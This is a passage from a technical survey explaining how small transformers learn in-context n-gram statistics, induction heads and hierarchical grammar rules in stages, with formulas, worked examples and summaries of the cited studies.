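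They also prove that two steps can be enough to reach the bigram strategy, but under more artificial conditions. Between the steps, the data change to chains in which both states have the same probability of staying, close to 1/2, and weight decay erases the weights from the first step. They write in the main text that the first step needs the larger learning rate, and suggest that this may be why the second phase takes longer in experiments. But the proof in the appendix uses the larger rate in the second step, so it doesn't support that explanation.

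### Why the loss stays flat

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) study the plateau in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. They show that the simpler strategies are *near-stationary points*, places in weight space where the gradient of the loss is almost zero. Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so a network slows down near such a point, even if much better weights exist elsewhere.

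For one weight θ, the gradient of the loss is

∂L/∂θ = E[ Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ∂ ln qᵢ / ∂θ ]

where q is the network's prediction, p is the true distribution of the next token, and the average runs over chains and sequences. The gradient combines the network's errors with the effect that a small change in θ would have on its predictions. It can be zero even when the errors are large, as long as they cancel.

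For example, suppose the next token is A with probability 0.9 after A B and 0.1 after B B, and that both pairs are equally common. A bigram predictor uses only the final B, so it gives A a probability of 0.5. That is 0.4 too low after A B and 0.4 too high after B B. If changing a weight shifts the prediction by the same amount in both cases, the improvement after one pair cancels the deterioration after the other. To improve, the network has to use the token two places back to treat the two cases differently.

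In the construction that Varre and colleagues analyse, a head that could fetch this token exists but outputs zero, and the second layer gives its output zero weight. Changing only the head or only the second layer so has no effect, just as the product uv stays at zero if u and v both start at zero and only one of them changes. As a result, no single weight has a gradient that would activate the head.

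Their theorem bounds the size of the gradient at each of these points by two terms. One depends on how far the counts in the context are from the true probabilities, and shrinks as sequences get longer. The other depends on how much attention goes to positions that don't match, and shrinks exponentially as the attention weights grow. The gradient vanishes only with infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. The result holds for any vocabulary size and any n, whereas the two-step calculation covers only bigrams over two states.

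Experiments with finite networks largely match the theorem's predictions. In a run on 4-grams, the loss plateaued at the levels of the lower-order predictors. In a run on trigrams with a five-token vocabulary and sequences of only 32 tokens, Varre and colleagues also examined the two first-layer heads at each plateau. At first, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. Later, both attended to the previous token, and the network behaved like a bigram predictor. As it left that plateau, one head shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the network became a trigram predictor. During the bigram stage, the second head therefore duplicated the first instead of outputting zero. The researchers note that their result also covers such solutions.

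The theorem is about particular points, and it doesn't establish whether training will bring a network near them, how long the network will stay, or in which direction it will leave. Varre and colleagues suggest that curvature in the loss or noise from random batches eventually carries the network away. Their analysis is also limited to a simplified two-layer transformer and the average loss over all possible data.

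Under some further assumptions, predictors that skip the most recent token, such as one that matches only the token two places back, can also be near-stationary. With independent random rows, that older token is just as informative as the previous one, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the network to learn ordinary bigrams first. If we dated stages by comparing the network only with unigrams, bigrams and trigrams, we could not identify a stage in which it used only the older token.

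### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Muşat and colleagues explain the timing for their label-recall task, in which the list has N item–label pairs. They prove that the three weight directions behind the induction head grow in a fixed order when only those directions can change. They count a direction as emerged when its value first passes 1/2.

The weight that copies the retrieved label to the output emerges first, after a time proportional to N. Until training shapes the attention layers, they average everything in the context. The right label makes up roughly 1/N of this average, so copying the average to the output is slightly better than predicting nothing. This resembles the unigram stage, in which the network also averages over the whole context.

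The model next learns the second-layer weight that matches the query with a label, after a time proportional to N². This match requires the label's position to contain some information about its item. The untrained first layer provides a little, because each position averages over all tokens so far. The first item makes up half of the average at the first label, which covers two tokens, but only a quarter at the second, which covers four. Each item therefore has a larger share of the average at its own label than at any other label, but in a long list this signal is weak. The weak signal and the right label's small share of the output together make the gradient proportional to 1/N².

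The weight that makes each label attend to its own item emerges last. By then the other two weights are in place, so its gradient is strong and it grows quickly. This explains how a circuit can develop for a long time and then abruptly start working. It also agrees with the two-step calculation, in which the second layer starts to match tokens before the first layer learns where to attend.

The total time is proportional to N² for large N, so a list twice as long takes about four times as long to learn. Experiments in the same simplified setting confirmed this. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the inputs are exactly orthogonal, that training is continuous and uses the average loss over all data, and that the query always refers to the last pair. It also uses squared error instead of cross-entropy.

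The quadratic law doesn't carry over directly to text. In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to networks trained on text, doubling the context length increases the number of tokens needed by about 30%. Each step then contains twice as many tokens, so the number of steps falls by about 35%. Differences between the tasks could account for this. The list task gives the network one prediction to learn from per sequence, and each extra pair adds another wrong answer to choose from. Text provides a prediction at every token, and repeated words often occur close together. Muşat and colleagues suggest that this clustering shortens the effective context, but they leave the question for future work.

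The order in which the layers learn may also depend on the set-up. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) study n-gram chains with a transformer that also has a feed-forward layer and normalisation. They prove that training converges in three phases. The feed-forward layer first learns which earlier tokens matter, then each head in the first attention layer settles on one of those tokens, and finally the second attention layer becomes more selective. However, Varre and colleagues point out that the proof assumes that the parts are trained in three separate stages and that the heads start with different targets, which removes the plateaus that the other work tries to explain. The phases therefore reflect the training schedule more than how a network learns when all its weights train together.

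### What the finished circuit computes

The work on training stages usually describes the final circuit as one that counts transitions. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that it can do something more flexible. When attention isn't perfectly sharp, the second layer also gives some weight to positions that don't match the current token, and the result is a mixture of bigram and unigram counts. For an ordinary Markov chain, the paper's formula for the probability of token m becomes

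P(m) = [n(m) + γ c(m)] / (n + γN), with γ = e^β − 1

Here n(m) is the number of times m has occurred since the first token, c(m) is the number of times m has followed the current token, and n and N are the corresponding totals over all tokens. The parameter β is the extra attention score a position receives for a match.

In the sequence A B A B C A B A, the seven tokens after the first are three As, three Bs and one C, and B has followed A three times. The formula then gives:

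| Attention to matches | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference (γ = 0) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Matches count four times as much (γ = 3) | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Matches only (γ → ∞) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best estimate | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Attending only to matches gives the pure transition frequencies, which are overconfident after three observations. A softer preference for matches comes closer to the best estimate. A network can match that estimate exactly, in the limit of sharp attention, if every sequence begins with a special marker token. The second layer can attend to the marker by a fixed amount, which adds the same amount to every token's count. The right amount reproduces the added 1s in (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k).

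The mixture also changes with the context. The bigram counts contribute a share of γN / (n + γN), which is 9/16 in the example with γ = 3. If the current token has never occurred before, N is zero and the prediction depends entirely on token frequencies. A fully trained network can therefore look like a unigram predictor on short or unusual contexts, and researchers need to account for this when they assign it to a stage by comparing it with reference predictors.

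Trained networks used both mechanisms on the paper's five-symbol chains. Without the marker, the second layer spread its attention over partial matches, where only one of the two previous tokens agreed. With the marker, it attended to exact matches and the marker, and the network's predictions were close to the best possible.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* also tests chains with related rows, where pairs ending in the same token tend to have similar successors. In these chains, a partial match is evidence about the next token. The trained networks kept using partial matches even with the marker, and they predicted better than any tested formula that adds a fixed constant to the counts. They also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to one on the older token, which makes sense because only pairs with the same most recent token have related rows.

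## Memorised bigrams against bigrams read from context

If every sequence comes from a new Markov chain, a network can only learn the transitions from its context. If part of the source stays the same between sequences, memorising also helps, and how much it helps depends on how much stays the same. The simplest case is a single fixed chain that generates every sequence.

### One fixed chain

On a fixed chain, the best prediction requires only a memorised table of transition probabilities and the current token. But when Makkuva and colleagues trained a one-layer network with tied weights, it got stuck predicting the token frequencies if the probabilities of leaving the chain's two states added up to more than 1. A simplified version of their model shows why.

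The Markov chain has states 0 and 1. In the network, a vector e marks the current token as a 1, and the output layer multiplies the final residual stream by a vector a to get the logit for the next token being a 1. Along the direct path from embedding to output alone, a current 1 changes this logit by a·e. With tied weights, a equals e, so the change is the squared length of e, which can't be negative. The network can therefore easily learn that a 1 makes another 1 more likely. But when the chain leaves state 0 with probability 0.5 and state 1 with probability 0.8, the next token is a 1 with probability 0.5 after a 0 and only 0.2 after a 1. A current 1 should then lower the logit, so a small nonzero e makes the predictions worse unless the other layers reverse its effect. Locally, the network does better by keeping e near zero and always predicting the long-run share of 1s, which is 0.38.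 In the trained network, a had a length of about 0.01, compared with 4.0 for the vector it multiplies.

Without weight tying, a·e can be negative, and Makkuva and colleagues prove that the same point becomes a saddle, where the loss decreases in some direction. In networks with two or more layers, the loss levelled off at the token-frequency value and then fell to the entropy rate. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Local to Global* that the starting weights and the chain's probabilities together determine whether a one-layer model converges to the best predictor or to a local minimum.

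The plateau can also become permanent in deeper networks. Makkuva and colleagues interleaved two independent copies of a chain, so each token depended on the one two positions earlier. Networks of every depth they tried then kept predicting the overall token frequencies, even with leaving probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. They learned the transitions only when the researchers limited attention to recent tokens, up to about 50 for one-layer networks and fewer for deeper ones. A possible reason is that untrained attention is nearly uniform, so with 100 tokens in view, the relevant token contributes only about 1% of what a head retrieves. But Edelman and colleagues' networks learned trigrams with 200 tokens of context, so a long context doesn't always prevent learning.

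### A source with two kinds of bigram

Some bigrams in text hold only within a document or a topic. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives the examples of "Avada", which "Kedavra" often follows in texts about Harry Potter, and "neural", which "network" typically follows in texts about machine learning. The trigger tokens in Bietti and colleagues' bigram-memory task imitate such pairs. For example, if "a" is the trigger, two sequences might be:

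- t h a k t h e r a k h e t h a …
- h e r a m t h a m h e t h a …

The next letter is k in one sequence and m in the other. All other transitions, such as t to h, come from the same chain in both sequences.

In the experiments, the shared chain uses the character bigrams of a Shakespeare text with 65 different characters, and each sequence has 256 characters. If the triggers are always the same and their outputs are drawn uniformly, a network that relies on its weights can only guess uniformly after a trigger, so its loss there is 4.17 nats. An induction head can reduce this loss to almost zero from the trigger's second occurrence onward. Bietti and colleagues therefore plot two loss curves for each run, one for the outputs of repeated triggers and one for tokens that follow the shared chain.

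A standard two-layer transformer predicted over 99% of the repeated outputs correctly when the triggers were fixed, and 95% when they changed with each sequence. A one-layer transformer predicted about 55% correctly.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* argues that a pure bigram source doesn't produce an induction head because its sequences often lack consistent repeated patterns. This is plausible when all sequences share one chain, but statistical induction heads do form when each sequence has its own chain, even though the same token can have several successors. They seem to form because the transitions differ between sequences, so the network can't memorise them.

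The choice of triggers also affects what a circuit score can detect. With fixed triggers, Bietti and colleagues found that the induction head responded only to those tokens. The usual prefix-matching test on random tokens would mostly miss such a head, since three triggers make up less than 5% of the vocabulary. With changing triggers, the head responded to every repeated token, and the retrieved token could differ from the shared chain's prediction. The network often predicted the retrieved token even when it was unlikely under the shared chain.

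### Weight matrices as associative memories

To date the parts of the circuit separately, Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an *associative memory*, which stores pairs of vectors. If u stands for input vectors and v for output vectors, the matrix

W = v_k u_aᵀ + v_e u_hᵀ

stores the pairs a → k and h → e. Multiplying it by the vector for a gives

W u_a = v_k (u_a · u_a) + v_e (u_h · u_a)

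If the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product is 1 for the matching vector and 0 for the others, so the result is v_k. Random vectors are nearly at right angles in high dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.09, so one matrix can store many pairs with little interference. Gradient descent creates these memories without any special design. In a simple prediction task, each step strengthens the pair i → k in proportion to how much the network underestimates the probability of k after i.

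The researchers then simplified the transformer by freezing its embeddings and several matrices at random values. This left four matrices to train, each with a known job:

| Matrix | Pairs it should store |
|---|---|
| W_K¹, first-layer keys | Each position with the position before it |
| W_K², second-layer keys | Each trigger with the copy of it that the first layer leaves at the next position |
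| W_O², second-layer output | Each retrieved token with the output vector for the same token |
| W_F, feed-forward layer | Each token with the log-probabilities of its successors in the shared chain |

For the first three, *recall* is the share of intended pairs for which the correct partner has the highest score. For W_F, the measure is instead the KL divergence between the shared chain and W_F's own predictions. These measurements give a circuit date for each matrix. But recall ignores the size of the scores. A key matrix with perfect recall may still have scores too small to focus attention, so recall can rise well before the predictions change.

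### The order in which the matrices learn

Bietti and colleagues first trained the induction circuit alone, without W_F and only on the outputs of repeated triggers. They froze some of the matrices for the first 300 iterations to see which ones could learn without the others.

1. W_O² learned the correct pairs even while attention was still nearly uniform. The two key matrices learned nothing until W_O² had done so. As in Muşat and colleagues' label-recall task, copying a uniform average of the context to the output already helps a little.
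2. W_K² learned more easily with W_K¹ frozen than the other way round, which suggests that the second layer learns before the first. The two learned best together.
3. W_K¹ learned the pairs for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later ones. The head only needs to find one earlier occurrence of each trigger, and the first occurrence is usually near the start.

Accuracy can stay close to chance until the last of the three memories is learned. In a simplified analysis where W_O² and W_K² have been learned but W_K¹ hasn't, each first-layer output is still an average over all tokens so far, so every position from the first trigger onward contains a trace of the trigger. The second layer attends to all of these positions, and the network tends to predict the trigger itself, which is usually wrong.

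Muşat and colleagues proved that the same order occurs in their task. Bietti and colleagues' theorem is weaker evidence for it, because they prove that one gradient step on each matrix, in this order, can produce the circuit, but they chose the order themselves. The freezing experiments are more convincing, particularly for W_O².

### Two dates in one run

When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices on the full task, the loss on the shared chain fell quickly, as did the KL divergence for W_F. Recall for W_O² also improved early, but this only slightly improved the outputs after triggers. Those outputs improved much more later, probably because the key matrices were slow to learn. The shared chain needs only one matrix, which gets training signal from most positions in a sequence, whereas the induction head needs three matrices to work together and learns only from repeated triggers.

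The model thus learns the two skills at different times in a single run, and Bietti and colleagues could delay the later one, in-context learning, by changing the triggers. Using fewer triggers, or only rare ones, slowed it, apparently because there were fewer outputs for training W_O². Changing the triggers with every sequence also slowed it, and here the key matrices seemed to be responsible, since W_K² had to store many more possible triggers. They base these explanations on the recall curves and present them as hypotheses.

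If the outputs follow the shared chain's bigrams, W_F can predict many of them from memorised bigrams, which probably leaves less training signal for the induction head. In this case, recall was worse for W_O² and W_K² but about the same for W_K¹, and the trained network was less accurate on unfamiliar outputs.

Later in training, recall for W_O² and the fit of W_F both got slightly worse, probably because W_F also receives the induction head's output and starts to use it. The intended pairs then no longer describe exactly what W_F does, so a falling recall score doesn't necessarily mean the network has lost a skill.

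The recall curves looked similar in a more realistic network with trained embeddings, normalisation and a non-linear feed-forward layer. But with four heads per layer, several heads shared the induction behaviour, so a score for any single head would understate it.

### A finite set of chains

Researchers can also draw K chains before training and generate each sequence from one of them, chosen at random. With K = 1, every sequence comes from the same fixed chain, and as K grows, the setup approaches drawing a new chain for every sequence. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten states each. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* develops a theory of the same setting.

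The theory has four reference predictors. Two *generalise* (G) from the context alone, and two choose among K *memorised* chains (M). Within each pair, one predictor uses the frequencies of single states (1) and the other uses those of neighbouring pairs of states (2). The *phases* G₁, G₂, M₁ and M₂ are the ranges of training time and K in which the corresponding predictor describes the network best.

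For example, a training set could contain only the sticky chain, which stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the alternating chain, which stays with probability 0.1. The context could be 0 0 0 1.

| Phase | How it predicts | Probability that the next state is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Repeats the state frequencies, here one 1 in four | 0.25 |
| G₂ | Estimates transitions, but has seen none out of state 1 | 0.50 |
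| M₁ | Chooses a chain by state frequencies, which are the same for both chains in the long run | 0.50 |
| M₂ | Chooses a chain by transitions | 0.82 |

For M₂, the three moves are stay, stay and leave. Their probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the sticky chain and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under the alternating one, so the sticky chain is nine times as likely. The probability of staying in state 1 is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

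M₂ does best on familiar chains because it needs only enough context to identify one of them. On a new chain that stays with probability 0.6, M₂ would assign the sticky chain a probability approaching 1. Its KL divergence from the true probabilities would approach 0.31 nats, while that of G₂ would approach zero. Testing the network on new chains therefore clearly distinguishes the two methods.

Park and colleagues also use two tests that don't require the exact predictors. In the first, they shuffle the context, which preserves the state frequencies but destroys the transitions, and check how much the predictions change. In the second, they check whether the network's predictions on a new chain are closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains, as they should be if the network has memorised the training set.

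Both pair-based phases use a first-layer head that attends to the previous state. In G₂, the second layer is a statistical induction head. In M₂, it attends broadly and averages information about all neighbouring pairs into one vector, which the last feed-forward layer uses to retrieve a memorised chain. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* tested this by replacing one sequence's vector with another's, and the network then predicted according to the second sequence's chain. An attention score for the previous state can therefore show when the network starts using pairs, but identifying which pair-based method it has learned also requires a score for the induction head.

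### How the number of chains changes the stages

The order of the stages depends on two thresholds, K₁* and K₂*:

| Number of chains | Stages during training |
|---|---|
| Below K₁* (about 94) | G₁, then M₁, then gradually M₂ |
| Between K₁* and K₂* (about 7,000) | G₁, then abruptly G₂, then M₂ |
| Above K₂* | G₁, then G₂ for good |

These estimates are for ten states and 64-dimensional vectors.

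The time at which G₂ begins, the *transition time*, doesn't depend on K as long as K is above K₁*. The theory explains it by two weak signals present during G₁. One favours attention to the previous state. In both the sticky and the alternating chain, the next state equals the state before the current one with probability 0.82, and random chains have a weaker tendency to do the same on average. The other signal favours matching in the second layer and comes from small differences between running averages, much as in Muşat and colleagues' task. Both signals push the weights toward the induction head, slowly at first, until the two layers begin to reinforce each other and the loss drops sharply.

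To test this, the researchers replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random one, which removes the first signal. Attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, as the theory predicts. For a network that trains on predictions at every position, the theory predicts a transition time proportional to N/(ln N)² for sequences of length N. Sequences of 1,024 states should therefore take about 2.6 times as many steps as sequences of 256. The paper confirms a related formula, N/ln N, for networks that predict only the last state.

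The threshold K₁* depends on how quickly the network memorises the chains compared with how quickly it learns an induction head. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but the time needed to learn the induction head stays the same. Whichever circuit first predicts better gains more influence on the output and receives more of the gradient, which slows the other's learning. In 64 runs near K = 94 with different random seeds, the network either reached G₂ early or hadn't reached it after 50,000 iterations. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention roughly doubled K₁*. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorising, raised K₁* tenfold. The threshold therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the source.

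K₂* seems to depend on the network's capacity. Above K₂*, the network can't store and retrieve the chains well enough for memorising to beat G₂. The value of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long networks trained on fewer chains took to begin memorising, and another method gives about 5,000. No finite run can show that a network would stay in G₂ forever. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, K₂* grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain, up to about 100 dimensions. Removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes this vector lowered K₂* by a factor of ten.

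Park and colleagues' experiments also show that these boundaries depend heavily on the set-up. With vectors four times as wide, the network needed 1,024 chains for G₂ to appear, 16 times as many as before. This fits the idea of a race, since a wider network can memorise faster. With only two states per chain, G₂ almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. With 128 chains and learned positional embeddings, the network spent a long time in M₁ before either pair-based method appeared, although 128 is above the estimated K₁*. A tester therefore can't predict the order from K alone and would have to compare each new configuration with all four predictors.

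### Solutions that fade

In one of Park and colleagues' runs with 128 chains, the KL divergence fell sharply at about step 600 on both familiar and new chains, as the induction head formed. It later rose again, but only on new chains, as the network moved from G₂ to M₂, which has a lower training loss. Such a change is hard to see in the training loss because it keeps falling.

To track the change, Park and colleagues modelled the network's predictions at each checkpoint as a weighted average of the four methods. They fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, but the weighted average also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall, which is good evidence that the weights describe a real change of method. They could also reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from the feed-forward neurons after the network returned to M₂, but not while it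 was in G₂.

When a solution fades, the step at which it ends can be harder to identify than the step at which it starts. The end could be the step at which performance on new chains starts to worsen, or the step at which M₂ gets more weight than G₂. The theory paper uses the step at which the training loss falls below the best loss G₂ can reach, which requires memorising. These steps may differ, because a network with slightly imperfect predictions can start to memorise before its loss falls that low.

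*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) also finds that a competing strategy replaces in-context learning after long training, and describes this strategy as a hybrid of learning in the weights and learning from context. M₂ is a hybrid in the same broad sense. It needs the context to identify the chain, so its predictions on familiar chains still improve as the context gets longer. Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between an early and a late token, would still show in-context learning on those chains after the induction head had gone.

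## How a grammar's parameters set when its rules are learned

When the training data came from a finite set of Markov chains, the number of chains affected which stages a network went through. Grammars have several parameters like this, and for some of them researchers can calculate how far a change should move a stage boundary. This is easiest when every parse tree has the same shape, because the network doesn't have to infer which tokens belong together.

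### The random hierarchy model

The *random hierarchy model* is a family of grammars with a fixed tree shape. Four numbers define it:

- v, the vocabulary size, is the number of different symbols at each level of the tree.
- m is the number of rules for each latent symbol, all equally likely.
- s is the number of symbols that each rule produces.
- L, the depth, is the number of levels of rules.

A sentence has s^L tokens. The rules are random, except that no two latent symbols can produce the same string, so a complete string determines the symbol that produced it. Since the v^s possible strings are divided among v symbols, m can be at most v^(s−1).

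A small example has v = 3, m = 2, s = 2 and L = 2, with top symbols P, Q and R, latent symbols A, B and C, and tokens x, y and z:

- P → A B, or C A
- Q → B B, or A C
- R → C C, or B A
- A → x y, or z z
- B → y x, or x z
- C → z y, or y y

To generate a sentence, one could start with P and choose P → A B, then A → z z and B → x z:

```
P
├── A
│   ├── z
│   └── z
└── B
    ├── x
    └── z
```

Suppose a network has to predict the last token of this sentence. A uniform guess has a loss of ln 3 = 1.10 nats. The third token, x, narrows the choice to y or z, because only the strings x y and x z begin with x. The first two tokens, z z, must come from A. Only P and Q have rules that begin with A, and the second symbol in those rules is B or C. Neither B nor C can produce x y, so the last token has to be z.

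The best average loss over all of this grammar's sentences is 0.69 nats given only the third token and 0.35 nats given all three. A network that learns the lower rules first should therefore plateau near 0.69 nats.

### Why deeper rules need more data

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, explain why the lower rules should come first. They start from the correlation between two tokens X and Y,

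C(μ, ν) = P(X = μ, Y = ν) − P(X = μ) P(Y = ν)

which is zero for all values μ and ν if the tokens are independent. In the small grammar, the third and fourth tokens are x and z with probability 1/6. If they were independent, the probability would be 1/9, so the correlation is 0.056. The root-mean-square correlation over all values is 0.064 between the last token and the third, but only 0.025 between the last token and the first. The link to the first token is weaker because it runs through the top of the tree and depends on three random choices of rule instead of one.

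In large random grammars, the typical correlation between two tokens whose nearest common ancestor is ℓ levels up is

C_ℓ ≈ √[ (1 − m/v^(s−1)) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1)) ]

Each additional level therefore makes the correlation m times weaker.

A network with P training examples can only estimate these correlations, and chance adds an error of about 1/(v√P). A correlation is usable once it is larger than this error. Setting the two equal gives the number of examples needed to use tokens that are connected ℓ levels up:

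P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

The numerator is the number of ways to generate the two tokens from their common ancestor. There are v choices for the ancestor, m for its rule, and m in each of the two branches at every level below.

In one of Cagnetta and Wyart's experiments, v is 32, m is 8, s is 2 and L is 3. The formulas then give the following steps, where the losses are upper bounds:

| Preceding tokens used | Examples needed | Loss (nats) |
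|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 340 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 1.4 million | 0.54 |

Each step needs m² = 64 times as many examples as the one before.

Correlations also allow a network to identify latent symbols. In the small grammar, the first two tokens affect the last one as follows:

| First two tokens | Last is x | Last is y | Last is z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x y or z z (from A) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
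| y x or x z (from B) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| z y or y y (from C) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Two strings from the same latent symbol have the same effect on the last token. With enough data to measure these effects, a network can group x y with z z and treat them as one symbol, then do the same with groups of groups. This greatly reduces the data it needs. The grammar with v = 32 and m = 8 has 67 million eight-token sentences, so an n-gram table would need at least that many examples. With one more level, there are about 10¹⁵ sentences of 16 tokens, but by the formula the network needs only about 90 million examples.

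All of this requires correlations. If m equals v^(s−1), every string is possible and equally likely, so there is nothing to learn. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* cites an earlier finding that learning becomes virtually impossible if the rules are chosen to remove the correlations relevant to the task.

### Predicted and measured steps

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on datasets of increasing size and found that the test loss fell in steps, close to the predicted dataset sizes and loss values. They describe the agreement as good but qualitative. When they limited how many preceding tokens a network could use, its loss stopped falling at the corresponding step. This is good evidence that the later drops come from using more distant tokens.

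They also looked for the latent symbols inside convolutional networks, which combined neighbouring tokens in a fixed pattern that matched the grammar's tree. They either replaced a latent symbol or kept it and chose a new rule for it, which changes the tokens below it. At about the predicted dataset sizes, the deeper layers stopped reacting to a new rule but still reacted to a new symbol, which means they had come to represent the symbol itself.

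The third step came earlier in convolutional networks than the formula predicts, probably because these networks use the same weights at every position. Once they learn a latent symbol in one place, they can recognise it everywhere. They can then use stronger correlations, so the data needed would grow as m^(ℓ+1) instead of m^(2ℓ−1). Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) added this difference to the theory in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* and confirmed that convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers do.

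The correlation argument shows when the data contain enough information, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent will use that information. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn these grammars level by level when trained to identify the top symbol of each sentence. There is still no such proof for transformers that predict tokens.

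The P_ℓ are sizes of training sets, not numbers of training steps. Cagnetta and Wyart trained a separate network for each point on their curves, continuing until it fitted its own dataset. If a network gets fresh data at every step, the number of steps is proportional to the number of examples, but how quickly it learns also depends on the optimiser.

The steps are sharp only when all rules are equally likely. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, instead gave the k-th most common rule at one level a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+a). The number of examples needed to learn a rule is inversely proportional to its probability. With a = 1 and eight rules per symbol, the rarest rule is 64 times less likely than the most common one. If these are the lowest-level rules, the network learns them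 over a 64-fold range of dataset sizes. That range is as wide as the gap between the first two steps when all rules are equally likely, so the first boundary is much harder to locate.

Cagnetta and Wyart found a similar link between data and usable context in real text, although one wouldn't expect clear steps there because its rules are uneven and its trees vary. In Shakespeare's plays, the correlation between characters falls roughly as the distance to the power −1.4. By the same noise argument, using a context twice as long should take about seven times as much data. The point at which networks with short contexts stopped improving on the plays was consistent with this estimate.

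### Dense and sparse grammars

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, measure learning in training steps and use a grammar in which a single parameter controls how many rules matter. In this *Random Language Model*, each symbol a can produce any of the V² ordered pairs of symbols b c, with probability

Q_a(b, c) = exp(β E_abc) / Σ exp(β E_ab′c′), summed over all pairs b′ c′

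The numbers E_abc are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ln V, and they stay fixed once the grammar exists. The *sparsity* parameter β sets how strongly differences in E affect the probability of each pair. At β = 0, all pairs are equally likely. With V = 48 and β = 1.2, a pair whose E is one standard deviation above the mean is about 11 times as likely as a pair at the mean. At β = 6, it is more than 100,000 times as likely, so a few pairs get almost all the probability.

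For large V, the effective number of rules per symbol grows as V^(2−β²/2) for β below 2 and stays roughly constant for β above 2. By this formula, a symbol in a *dense* grammar with β = 1.2 and V = 48 uses about 140 of its 2,304 possible pairs, while a symbol in a *sparse* grammar uses only a few. *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026) analyses this transition with methods from statistical physics, where β corresponds to an inverse temperature.

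Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained two-layer transformers to predict the last token of four-token sentences. For each grammar, they calculated two reference losses, one for a predictor that uses only the third token and one for a predictor that uses all three preceding tokens. They dated each part of the fall in loss by the step at which the loss was halfway between that part's starting and final levels.

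In the dense grammar, the loss fell to the first reference level, stayed there, and later fell to the second. At V = 48, the plateau covered roughly three powers of ten in training steps. In the sparse grammar, the loss fell from the level of uniform guessing to the final level without a plateau. The information from the first two tokens was no less important there, since the second part of the fall was larger relative to the first than in the dense grammar.

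They then varied V and fitted each date to a power of V:

| Grammar | First halfway date | Second halfway date |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (β = 1.2) | V^1.00 | V^3.04 (± 0.34) |
| Intermediate (β = 2) | V^0.73 | V^2.06 (± 0.37) |
| Sparse (β = 6) | V^0.44 for the whole fall | |

Doubling the vocabulary of the dense grammar thus doubles the time to the first date and multiplies the time to the second by about eight, so the ratio of the second to the first grows about fourfold. In the sparse grammar, doubling the vocabulary increases the learning time by less than half. The intermediate grammar still had two stages, but they were closer together. Those runs used a smaller network, so only the exponents are comparable.

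The exponents depend on the rule used to date each stage. For the first stage of the dense grammar, the exponent rises to 1.45 if the stage is dated to the step where only 10% of the fall in loss remains. The halfway rule also gives two dates for the sparse grammar, because the loss has to pass both halfway points. Two dates are therefore evidence of two stages only if there is also a plateau between them.

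### Where the exponents come from

The difference between V and √V already appears in two-token sentences, where there is no hierarchy to learn. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain it with a simple table that has one adjustable logit for each pair of tokens. They train this table with Adam, a common optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size. The number of steps needed to learn a pair is then roughly

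t ≈ D σ / (η |μ| √B)

where D is how far the logit has to move, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its gradient, η is the learning rate and B is the batch size.

1. In a sparse grammar, a given first token occurs in only about 1/V of the examples. This makes μ about 1/V and σ about 1/√V, so σ/μ grows as √V. D grows only as ln V, so learning takes about √V ln V steps.
2. In a dense grammar, each pair has a probability of about 1/V², which makes σ about 1/V. μ is about as large as the typical correlation C between the tokens, and D is about V²C. The correlation cancels, so learning takes about V steps.

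Plain gradient descent, which doesn't divide updates by gradient size as Adam does, would need about V steps to learn the sparse grammar and V² to learn the dense one, where V is the vocabulary size. The optimiser can therefore change how learning time scales with vocabulary size, even for the same grammar.

The table followed both predictions when trained with two examples per batch. The transformers used larger batches, where one of the assumptions fails for sparse grammars, so Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta treat the explanation as a heuristic there. The explanation also covers only the first stage. The V³ of the second stage has not yet been derived, and they leave open whether the correlation argument explains it.

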